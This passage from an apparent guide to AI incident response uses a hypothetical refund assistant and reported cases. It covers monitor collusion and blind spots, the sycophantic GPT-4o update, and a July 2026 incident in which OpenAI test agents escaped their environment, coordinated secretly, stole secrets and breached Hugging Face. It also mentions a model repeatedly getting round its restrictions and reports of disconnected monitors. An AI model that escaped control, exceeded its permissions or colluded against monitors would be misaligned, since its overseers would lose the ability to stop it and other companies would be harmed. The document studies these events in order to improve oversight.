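OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the monitor's false-negative rate on open-ended real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly in a separate test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI said this test was easier than real use in several ways. The absence of top-severity alerts is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the monitor had reviewed 30 million trajectories and would recognise every case of scheming, the rule of three would put the rate of scheming below 1 in 10 million. If it would recognise only one case in ten, the limit would be 1 in a million, and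 if it couldn't recognise scheming at all, the absence of alerts would set no limit on the rate.

#### One OpenAI model judging another

Readers also asked why OpenAI trusted its newest model to report on agents built from similar models. If the agents were scheming, the monitor might be scheming too and not report them. The researcher agreed that OpenAI should watch for such collusion and measure it. He still thought it made sense to rely mainly on the most capable models, partly because most of the misbehaviour OpenAI saw was an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it. He also said several different monitors, including older models, reviewed every trajectory.

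A model can be too lenient without intending to deceive. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that a model's judgement of an action can change when the context implies that the model took it. The effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer, where a coding monitor most needs to be strict. A team can probably reduce this bias by giving the monitor the transcript in a fresh session and presenting it as another agent's work.

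That may not remove models' separate bias towards text that resembles their own. *Self-Attribution Bias* cites research that traces this preference to familiarity, and other research that finds it between models with similar designs. An older OpenAI model might therefore share some of the newest one's blind spots. If three monitors each miss 10 per cent of violations, together they will miss only 0.1 per cent if their misses are independent, but still 10 per cent if they all miss the same ones. OpenAI could check for shared blind spots by planting violations and counting how many get past every monitor. Including a monitor from another company would also help.

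#### Later changes

OpenAI has since widened its monitoring, and said in November 2026 that it monitored frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools. Claims of coverage still need independent checks, because METR and Redwood Research found a gap in Codex monitoring that dates from the months after the March figures.

In December, OpenAI repeated that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. It also warned that its findings reflect how its own researchers work and may not apply elsewhere. The retailer shouldn't assume that its refund assistant will misbehave as rarely as a coding agent at OpenAI, or in the same ways.

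The retailer also can't rely on OpenAI's staff to review its alerts. OpenAI has adapted its monitoring for some outside use of its most capable models, but NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI does not routinely send those cases to its own human reviewers. Where the monitoring system can intervene, it pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, who then have to sort them.

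## Responding when a model behaves unexpectedly

Once an analyst confirms that an alert is real, the team decides how much of the system to stop. A narrow action, such as blocking one phrase, leaves most customers unaffected but may not stop all the harm. Pausing the whole system is more certain to work, but customers lose the service.

### Containment actions, from narrow to broad

The table shows how the retailer might use seven actions. The times are rough estimates and assume that someone has prepared and tested each action beforehand.

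| Action | At the retailer | Speed | What it breaks | Can the team reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a pattern | Reject messages containing a phrase that has led to wrong refunds | Minutes | Honest messages with the same phrase | Yes, immediately |
| Tighten a filter | Block replies that score above 0.35 for unauthorised promises, instead of 0.5 | Minutes | More harmless replies | Yes, immediately |
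| Remove a tool | Take away the assistant's refund tool | Minutes | All automatic refunds | Yes, though staff may have to finish some tasks by hand |
| Revoke credentials | Cancel the key that gives the assistant access to the payments system | Minutes | Anything else that uses the same key | Only by issuing a new key |
| Restore an earlier version | Go back to Friday's instructions or last month's model | Minutes for instructions, up to a day or so for a model | Any improvements since then | Yes, if the team kept both versions |
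| Switch off a feature | Stop the assistant from handling returns | Minutes | All help with returns in the chat | Yes, but customers will have been waiting |
| Pause the system | Take the assistant offline | Minutes | Everything, including answers about opening hours | Yes, but with a longer queue |

After the £240 refund, the retailer's analyst removed the assistant's access to refunds. This was sensible because nobody knew what had caused the overpayments, so there was no pattern to block. Removing access stopped the losses whatever the cause, and the assistant could still answer questions.

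Revoking credentials goes further than removing a tool. If the assistant has revealed its payments key to someone, the key will keep working until the retailer cancels it. However, if the program that closes the accounts each night uses the same key, cancelling it will make that program fail too. The retailer can avoid this by giving each agent its own key.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes some ways to restrict an agent without stopping it completely. A team can make the agent simulate its actions instead of carrying them out, or require a person to approve each one. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) matches containment to the type of system. It suggests resetting the memory of an assistant that has one, and quarantining the source if an assistant retrieves documents.

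Some of these actions destroy evidence. If the retailer resets the assistant's memory, the analyst may never learn what was in it. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containing an incident, while Microsoft recommends containing the incident before investigating it. The retailer can usually follow both recommendations by removing the refund tool first, which erases nothing, and then copying the memory before resetting it.

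Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. When one of OpenAI's models published work without permission, OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but other people had already reused it. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) points out that agents' side effects can also build up across many steps and tools, which makes recovery harder. The retailer's assistant might have refunded a customer, cancelled a delivery and changed her address before anyone stopped it, and staff would have to check all three.

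In a system built by Xiao and colleagues, the agent checks for relevant kinds of incident after each use of a tool and repairs any damage itself. If it finds that a sensitive file has been copied to an unprotected folder, for example, it deletes the copy, abandons its task and writes a rule to block similar plans in future. Across three types of agent, the system detected more than 90 per cent of incidents, and its repairs and new rules succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

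These are good results, but the agent that caused the incident also decides whether one has occurred. A team using this method should confirm the repair from a separate record and copy the evidence before the agent deletes anything.

### Why deployers have fewer options

A provider can retrain a model, change the classifiers around it or restore an older version for everyone. A deployer that rents the model can't retrain it or change those classifiers, and can go back to an older version only while the provider still offers it. CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness, its built-in guardrails and the infrastructure that runs it. It makes deployers responsible for their prompts, their own filters, compliance monitoring and detecting incidents.

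A deployer may also have to wait for a repair. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults made some of Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), one fault sent requests to the wrong type of server, affecting 16 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September. The fix had fully reached Anthropic's own platform by 16 September and Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells the models, by 18 September.

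A retailer using Bedrock couldn't have corrected the routing itself. It could have moved safely to another model only if it had already tested its instructions and checks with that model. A web form that passes refund requests to staff is a cheaper fallback and works whichever supplier has the problem.

The retailer controls the assistant's tools, credentials and instructions, which often matter most in stopping harm. It can cut off refunds in minutes without asking the supplier, which may not be able to see that the refunds are wrong.

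### Microsoft's three stages

Suppose customers discover a sentence that makes the assistant promise refunds it isn't authorised to give, and the sentence spreads on a forum. Microsoft would divide the response into three stages.

In the first hour, the team tries to reduce the harm. The retailer might block the sentence and send all refund requests to staff. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* says a team should be able to carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn the cause. Harm may already have continued for days before anyone declares the incident.

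Over the next 24 hours, the team looks for related cases and widens its protections. The retailer would search past conversations for the sentence and paraphrases of it, then extend its filter to cover them. Microsoft says this stage can involve thousands of related items, so teams need automation. The retailer would also use the results to identify customers who had received a promise, because it would have to decide whether to honour those promises.

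The last stage is to fix the source, which can take days or weeks. The retailer might rewrite its instructions, retrain its classifier on the new examples and make the payments system reject unapproved refunds. Microsoft considers this timescale acceptable because the earlier stages have given the team time to work on the fix.

Microsoft warns against keeping block lists as a permanent solution, because people will adapt to get past them. Customers on the forum could change two words and get past the retailer's block by the afternoon. The list may also keep growing until it blocks honest customers and nobody remembers why many of the entries are there. It would be sensible to give each entry an expiry date, so that someone has to decide whether to keep it.

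Microsoft also recommends a watch period after every stage, with explicit criteria for ending it. Because outputs vary, the team needs to watch how the model behaves under varied conditions, not rely on one good test. Watching after each stage also shows which action helped. If the retailer blocks the sentence, rewrites the instructions and changes the model on the same day, it won't know which of these it can safely reverse.

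A team should also monitor a model after removing a temporary fix. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a fault in how its software chose words. It removed the workaround in August 2025 because it believed it had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding, and this fault became one of the three problems that summer.

Microsoft says the staged approach requires coordination that teams with immature processes may be unable to sustain. A small retailer could reduce the burden by writing one page for each stage, stating who is in charge, what must be true before the stage ends and when to call for more help.

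### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. No attacker was involved. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

OpenAI's written standard for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI's checks before release did not test for it. The tests it did run generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style.

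OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The new version seemed popular, so OpenAI released it despite the testers' unease. It later called this the wrong decision. The comparison was a poor check for sycophancy because people often like being flattered, so sycophancy could have made the new version more popular.

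The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

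Changing the prompt first was sensible because it was much faster than replacing the model, though OpenAI gives no figures for how much the new prompt helped. OpenAI could restore the earlier model without knowing the cause of the problem, which was fortunate because the cause was complicated. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

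About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of bad advice could affect many of them. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when users' ratings are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates earlier.

### Finding the cause

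Unexpected behaviour can come from a model's training, its instructions, the text it retrieves or a combination of these. Investigators can often narrow down the cause by finding where the behaviour is most common, then changing one thing at a time. Both methods depend on records of which version handled each conversation.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated a fairly harmless problem, its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins. Responses using ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 per cent of all responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI then examined its training rewards and found that the one for this personality tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit also grew in nearly the same proportion when the model was not using the personality, which suggests that it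 had spread during training.

OpenAI had already started training its next model, GPT-5.5, when it found the cause. GPT-5.5 showed the same behaviour, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt as a stopgap. A deployer could have noticed the behaviour and added a similar instruction, but couldn't have examined the training rewards.

Investigators can test a model's instructions by removing one line at a time and seeing what changes, a method called ablation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company did this in April 2026, after users complained that its coding tool had got worse. One of the tests showed that an instruction to keep answers short caused a 3 per cent drop in performance. Anthropic had tested that instruction internally for weeks before release without seeing a problem, and found the drop only when it used a broader set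 of tests.

That instruction was one of three changes behind the complaints. Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a bug had been deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. The changes began on different dates and affected different users, so together they looked like a general decline. A team facing a similar mix of complaints should sort them by date, product and model version before looking for a single explanation.

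Some instructions cause trouble only when the model reads certain text. In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted hateful replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update had restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Grok account said that ablation had identified the lines responsible. One told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to produce more hate speech in a thread that already contained it.

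The retailer could use the method from the grinder case to investigate its unexplained £240 refund. Suppose Saturday's new instructions told the assistant to follow the company's help articles, and one article tells human staff to settle complaints about faulty goods immediately. The analyst would rerun the conversation 100 times with each combination and count the refunds that break the limit.

| Instructions | Without the help article | With the help article |
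|---|---|---|
| Friday's | 0 | 1 |
| Saturday's | 2 | 38 |

Neither the new instructions nor the article does much harm alone, but together they cause an unapproved refund in 38 runs. If the analyst had tested the article only with Friday's instructions, she would have wrongly cleared it. She could also test the same combination on a different model. If that model broke the limit in only 4 runs, the original model's training would probably be part of the explanation too.

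### Testing a fix when outputs vary

Suppose an assistant makes an unapproved refund in 2 per cent of runs. The team changes the assistant's instructions, runs the conversation ten times and sees no failures. This is almost no evidence that the change worked, because all ten runs would be clean 82 per cent of the time without it. Even 50 runs would all be clean 36 per cent of the time.

If a model fails in 2 per cent of runs, the probability of seeing only clean runs falls below 5 per cent at 149 runs (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049). After 149 clean runs, the team can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is now below 2 per cent. The rule of three gives almost the same number of runs (3 ÷ 0.02 = 150). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had seen no complications.

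A rate of unexpected behaviour just below 2 per cent may still be too high for an assistant that handles many requests. To show that the rate is below 0.2 per cent, the team would need about 1,500 runs without the behaviour.

A useful fix can also fail this test. If a fix cut the failure rate from 2 to 0.5 per cent, the model would still have a 53 per cent chance of failing at least once in 149 runs. The team could decide in advance to do 236 runs and allow one failure, which gives the same 95 per cent confidence. It shouldn't keep adding runs until the result looks good, because that makes a useless fix more likely to pass.

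*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes three verdicts for such tests: pass, fail and inconclusive. In its worked example, an agent has to succeed at least 85 per cent of the time. After 50 runs, the lower limit of the estimate is only 78.9 per cent, so the verdict is inconclusive. Allowing this verdict is better than forcing a pass or fail, but during an incident the team still has to decide whether to restore the service. If the service handles payments, the team should probably treat an inconclusive result as a failure.

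#### What the clean runs cover

The calculation assumes that the runs are roughly independent and that the test resembles real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out the same conditions. If the retailer replays one conversation about a coffee grinder 149 times, it learns how the assistant handles that conversation, but not whether the assistant also behaves correctly when a customer has two orders, writes in French or argues for an hour.

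The team should run the old version in the same test. If the old version doesn't fail there either, the test may not reproduce the conditions that caused the problem, and the new version's clean runs are weak evidence that the problem is fixed. For example, Anthropic initially failed to reproduce the faults that users were reporting in its coding tool, both in its own use and in tests.

The retailer can learn more from its 149 runs by concentrating on the kind of conversation that went wrong. Suppose all the failures involve vouchers, which appear in 4 per cent of refund conversations. If the assistant passes 149 varied voucher conversations, its failure rate in them is probably below 2 per cent, so these failures would affect less than 0.1 per cent of all refund conversations. The retailer still needs to test some conversations without vouchers, in case the fix has caused a new problem there.

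A model may fail in a way that nobody thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes how to estimate an upper limit on the chance of meeting a kind of failure that has not yet appeared. The limit remains valid even if the team checks it repeatedly as results arrive, so the team can stop testing as soon as it has enough evidence. Someone still has to recognise a new kind of failure when it occurs.

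A fix that doesn't depend on the model is much easier to test. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that a low-cost model succeeded at 29.6 per cent of airline tasks on a single attempt, but only 8.0 per cent on all five attempts. Policy violations produced no error message, so one run gave little idea of whether the agent would comply next time. A fixed check in software can block a known violation every time. If the retailer puts its refund limit into the payments system, it can test the code with a few amounts just above and below £100, including a total split across two refunds on the same order.

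### OpenAI's paused long-running model

OpenAI reported in a July 2026 post that, after pausing internal use of its long-running model, it had to change the model as well as the safeguards. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got round it. OpenAI's tests had not captured this behaviour.

Only a limited group inside OpenAI was using this model, so pausing it was easier than withdrawing GPT-4o. OpenAI was also monitoring that use closely, which is how it found the problem.

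OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests and found that changes which improved the model's results on them also led to safer behaviour in real use. This is encouraging because a model can sometimes learn to pass a test without improving more generally. A team that copies the approach should keep some of its failures out of training and use them to test the new version.

OpenAI's models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. OpenAI trained the model to remember them better, and says this helped it keep behaving as intended. OpenAI also added a trajectory monitor that can pause a session. The user then reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the monitor was wrong.

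That arrangement keeps false alarms from ending useful work, but a user with a deadline may be too quick to decide that the monitor was wrong. OpenAI could check for this by having a second person review a sample of the sessions that users resumed.

OpenAI replayed earlier failures with the new safeguards, then restored limited access. It made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and later adjusted them to interrupt less often. By the time of the post, several weeks later, it had seen no serious case of the model getting round them. This is modest evidence, because few people had access and the monitor might have missed something. But because OpenAI restored access to a small group first, another failure would probably have done less damage.

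### Closing an incident without a single cause

The retailer may never identify a single cause for its £240 refunds. The new instructions, the help article and the model all contributed, and the problem might have been rare if any one of them had been absent. Microsoft says that investigators may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect, and that a team's process should let it move forward without waiting for certainty.

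In September 2025, Anthropic reversed a change to its Sonnet 4 model because it suspected that the model had a fault. It had confirmed the same fault in Haiku 3.5 but couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4, even after extensive investigation. The reversal was reasonable because it had little downside, while leaving the fault in place could have harmed many users.

A team can close an incident once it has stopped the harm, dealt with the people affected, tested its fixes under the conditions that caused the trouble, and made someone responsible for each remaining weakness. The incident report should separate what the team confirmed from what it only suspects, so that nobody later mistakes a guess for an established cause.

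The team also needs to decide when to stop monitoring. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the September incident, shows that the company announced fixes on 12 September and closed the incident on the 17th. A deployer should set its own closing date, because a supplier may close an incident before the fix has reached every platform.

How long a watch period should last depends on how rare the failure was and how heavily people use the system. If the retailer's assistant makes 40 refunds a day and 2 per cent of them used to break the rule, the retailer needs 149 clean refunds, which will take about four days. If only one in 1,000 broke the rule, it would need about 3,000 clean refunds, or 75 days. The watch also has to be longer if the check misses some violations. With a check that catches only 80 per cent of them, the four-day watch becomes nearly five.

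The retailer probably won't want to keep an incident open for 75 days. It could restore the service earlier by having a supervisor approve every refund above a low limit, then raise the limit as evidence builds up. If another £240 refund gets through after the incident closes, the analyst should reopen that case, because its tests will already have ruled out some explanations.

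## The alerts before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test left their permitted environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. A team at OpenAI had seen agents breaking the rules in late May, and OpenAI's security tools had raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. Staff investigated both alerts, but the agents either kept running or soon started again.

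The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the harm, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

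### What staff knew and what they chose

The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | What people knew | Who could act | What they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The team itself, at least by warning others | OpenAI doesn't say |
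| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym and saw the message board | On-call response staff | They advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage and another alert, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Incident responders and their leaders | They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
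| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not know about the intrusion | Hugging Face's security team | It detected the activity and stopped it |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in | OpenAI's staff | They asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity linked to the same internal service | Incident responders | They began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
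| 20 July | The two companies found that their evidence matched | Responders at both companies | OpenAI blocked the test completely, and disclosed its part in the breach the next day |

On 27 June, the responders already knew which test was causing the scanning and had seen the message board, so the alert was neither missed nor a false positive. OpenAI doesn't explain why on-call staff let the test continue. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, so they may have thought the link to ExploitGym explained the alert. But OpenAI's research network wasn't one of the practice targets the test gave the agents.

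The responders also did not know that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service on 26 June, the day before the alert. OpenAI did not find the evidence until 5 July. A quick look at the service's list of administrators might have changed the decision.

One team saw the message board in late May, and responders saw it again on 27 June, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response in early July didn't know about it or understand its significance. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet, though it would be more exact to say that one team knew.

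OpenAI's repairs on 5 and 6 July were sensible because they closed the known way in and removed the credentials that the agents shared. The rebuild also deleted the messages as a side effect. But agents regained internet access within about a day of the tests resuming, and OpenAI's timeline lists no further alert until 19 July. Someone looking for unexpected internet traffic and new messages between agents during that first week would have had a good chance of noticing the renewed access.

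All three tool alerts came at weekends, on Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July. The intrusion at Hugging Face also began on a Saturday. OpenAI doesn't say whether staffing affected its decisions.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. Starting at 14:43, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Staff would probably have prevented this if they had paused the test within 30 minutes.

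OpenAI learned of its role in the breach partly by accident. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied it had already done so because the attacker had used them. According to OpenAI's report, the name of one of OpenAI's servers had also turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.

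### Where Reuters and OpenAI differ

In July, before OpenAI's technical report, Reuters published an account based on interviews with Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and unnamed sources. The Straits Times ran it as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The account agrees with OpenAI on the dates of the intrusion, but not on when the companies first spoke. Wolf and three other sources say this was on or around 20 July, while OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. Both could be right if the sources weren't counting a routine customer enquiry.

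The accounts also differ on who discovered the breach. In its first disclosure on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack on Hugging Face and then said that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally". Reuters' sources said OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. The technical report supports the sources, because the alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and at first nothing connected it with Hugging Face.

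One source told Reuters that monitoring systems had been found disconnected in earlier tests of the models. Reuters could not establish whether this was related to the breach, and OpenAI's report doesn't mention the disconnection. It would be serious if the agents had disconnected the monitors themselves. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't respond when Reuters asked what they were.

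In September, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, described an even earlier warning. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, had found evidence that OpenAI's agents were probing Hugging Face from 13 May, about two weeks before OpenAI's internal team noticed anything. Researchers told Reuters that this seemed to go beyond what OpenAI had described in its report, though they saw no sign that the probing had led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event.

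Outside investigators can't settle most of these differences. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also published, three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They studied how the agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July, concentrating on the last week. That period excludes the late-May observations and the response after 13 July, so readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI for what its staff knew and why they acted as they did.

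OpenAI's wording also varies. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, says they "should have", which is closer to admitting a mistake.

### Testing with the guardrails off

OpenAI wanted ExploitGym to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. This was reasonable, because with the classifiers on, a low score might only have meant that they were working.

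However, the agents ran without other production safeguards. They didn't have the usual system prompts, which encourage them to stay within bounds, or auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need extra permissions before they go ahead. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, including the March system, didn't cover these tests either.

A monitor that only raises alerts doesn't stop a model from solving a task, so OpenAI could probably have kept one running without spoiling the measurement. It could also have blocked attempts to leave the test environment while still allowing attacks on the practice targets.

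OpenAI later tested how much the missing safeguards might have helped. In preliminary experiments, production settings reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined.

A hundredfold reduction may not be enough in a test as large as ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. If agents compromised infrastructure in 10 per cent of attempts, that reduction would still leave about one case each time OpenAI ran the full test. One agent could then share what it had found. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 700 agents eventually joined the attack.

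OpenAI also says its production classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. This is weaker evidence, because a classifier that detects hacking should also flag honest attempts at the test. If every run raised an alert, staff would still have to work out which agents had left the test environment.

### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

In August, OpenAI claimed that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The company said its monitors were very effective at flagging the activity in retrospective tests, but gave no detection or false-positive rates.

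OpenAI provided more detail in October. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI had replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring in place. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

This makes the claim more believable, but it's still OpenAI's own judgement in hindsight. During its investigation, the company used what it learned to make its monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved. If the replay used an improved monitor, OpenAI tested it on a case it had already studied, and the result would be weak evidence of how well the monitor can detect a different kind of escape.

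The timing also depends on which escape OpenAI counted. Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face early on 11 July. An alert 30 minutes after they regained access would have come about 76 hours before the extraction. The 30-hour figure fits better with a later escape, which OpenAI dates to late on 9 July. If the company counted from then, the replay doesn't show whether the monitor would have reacted to the earlier internet access, or to what happened in May and June.

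A replay of one serious incident can't measure false alarms, and too many of those could lead staff to dismiss a real alert. Reuters' sources said OpenAI often ran several tests at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

Even a correct page would have helped only if staff had acted on it. Two weeks before the breach, they received a correct alert and decided to let the test continue.

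A better test of OpenAI's claim would use a fixed version of the monitor that nobody had adjusted for this incident. People outside the monitoring team could run it on all the recorded agent activity from May to July, including ordinary tests, and count what it caught and how often it was wrong. OpenAI could test its staff separately by staging an escape on a Saturday night without warning them and timing how long they took to pause the run.

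Like the real escape that OpenAI's monitoring caught in September, outside assessments may be better evidence than the replay. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether the company's safeguards would detect a model secretly working against its developers. That should test the monitors more broadly, but it won't establish what would have happened in July.

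### What OpenAI changed

The August rule is the change most relevant to the June mistake. Under this rule, staff should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The responders on 27 June could not have shown that the alert was false, because they had confirmed that the activity was real.

However, the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and network scanning during a hacking test might not have qualified. OpenAI said it was also developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. The message board should have qualified under that list, even if the scanning did not.

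The 30-minute limit for a decision and the 30-minute target for notifying staff don't cover what happens when nobody answers. In August, OpenAI was still building software to end a test if the people it paged didn't respond within "a short period of time". Until that software works, the rule depends on someone seeing the page and responding.

OpenAI also promised more sensors on its research machines, decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them, and automated checks that its security controls still work. It said it would specify which teams must respond to an incident and who may pause work, notify affected companies, or approve a restart.

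Later reports suggest that some of the changes are in place. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November and has deployed across its research infrastructure. Each research job receives an identification number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once someone orders a stop, the model can keep producing output for that job for at most 35 seconds.

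If Control Room fails, the system refuses all requests to the models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language report of 10 November, says this protection already covered research on frontier models and would extend to other research within days. It also says that a monitor can trigger a stop itself.

| Change promised in August | Position by mid-November |
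|---|---|
| Monitor frontier training and evaluations | In place, according to OpenAI |
| Page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts | Only for frontier training runs in October |
| Pause within 30 minutes unless the alert is false | Announced as a rule, but without figures on how often staff follow it |
| Stop research jobs quickly | In place through Control Room |
| Stop a test automatically if nobody answers | Technically possible, but it's unclear whether an unanswered page triggers a stop |
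| Decide who may stop and restart work | Unclear |

The limit on paging matters because ExploitGym was an evaluation, not a training run. If OpenAI paged staff about evaluations only during working hours, an alert like the one on Saturday 27 June might have waited until Monday.

Control Room wouldn't have changed the June decision either, since it acts only after a person decides to stop something or a monitor triggers a stop. It would have been more useful on 19 July, when responders needed to stop many runs. These reports also rely on OpenAI's own announcements, which are better evidence that the tools exist than that they work under pressure.

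### What an ordinary deployer can use

The retailer with the refund assistant is very unlikely to have an incident like this one, because its assistant can't run code and usually finishes a conversation within minutes. OpenAI had trained its research model to be highly persistent, and gave its agents unusually long to work on tasks that were sometimes impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A retailer whose developers use coding agents has more reason to worry, because those agents can run code and may work for hours.

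The retailer can switch off the refund tool, so it doesn't need to copy Control Room, but it could still make the mistake OpenAI made on 27 June. Suppose an alert shows that the assistant has made 30 refunds in ten minutes. The analyst finds that developers are testing a new version, so she closes the alert. But someone has accidentally connected the test version to the live payments system, and the refunds are real. Before closing the alert, she should have checked whether the test was supposed to move money and whether any had left the account.

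The retailer should also keep employees' observations and closed alerts in one place, where analysts can search them by tool. If a supervisor noticed odd refunds in May and an analyst closed a related alert in June, whoever handles the next alert in July should see both.

An automatic pause is easier for the retailer than for OpenAI. If nobody answers a critical alert within 30 minutes, the payments system could hold all automatic refunds until someone does. A false alarm would make some customers wait until Monday for their refunds, whereas at OpenAI it might interrupt an expensive experiment.

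Finally, the retailer should check its own systems when other companies report problems. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had found its own agents in control of an internal service twelve days earlier, but it didn't connect them with the breach until three days after it asked. If the retailer's payments company reports strange refund requests, an analyst should that same day compare their times and account numbers with the assistant's records.

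## Who monitors, who can stop a model and who must report

The retailer described so far rents a model directly and writes its own instructions for it. Many companies instead buy a finished assistant from a software firm, which rents the model from a provider. The company, the software firm and the provider then share the job of noticing when the assistant breaks a rule.

### Three companies and one wrong answer

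The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers companies that develop, train and distribute models. A separate guide for application providers covers software firms. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) covers deployers and makes them responsible for controlling the risks of AI inside their own organisations.

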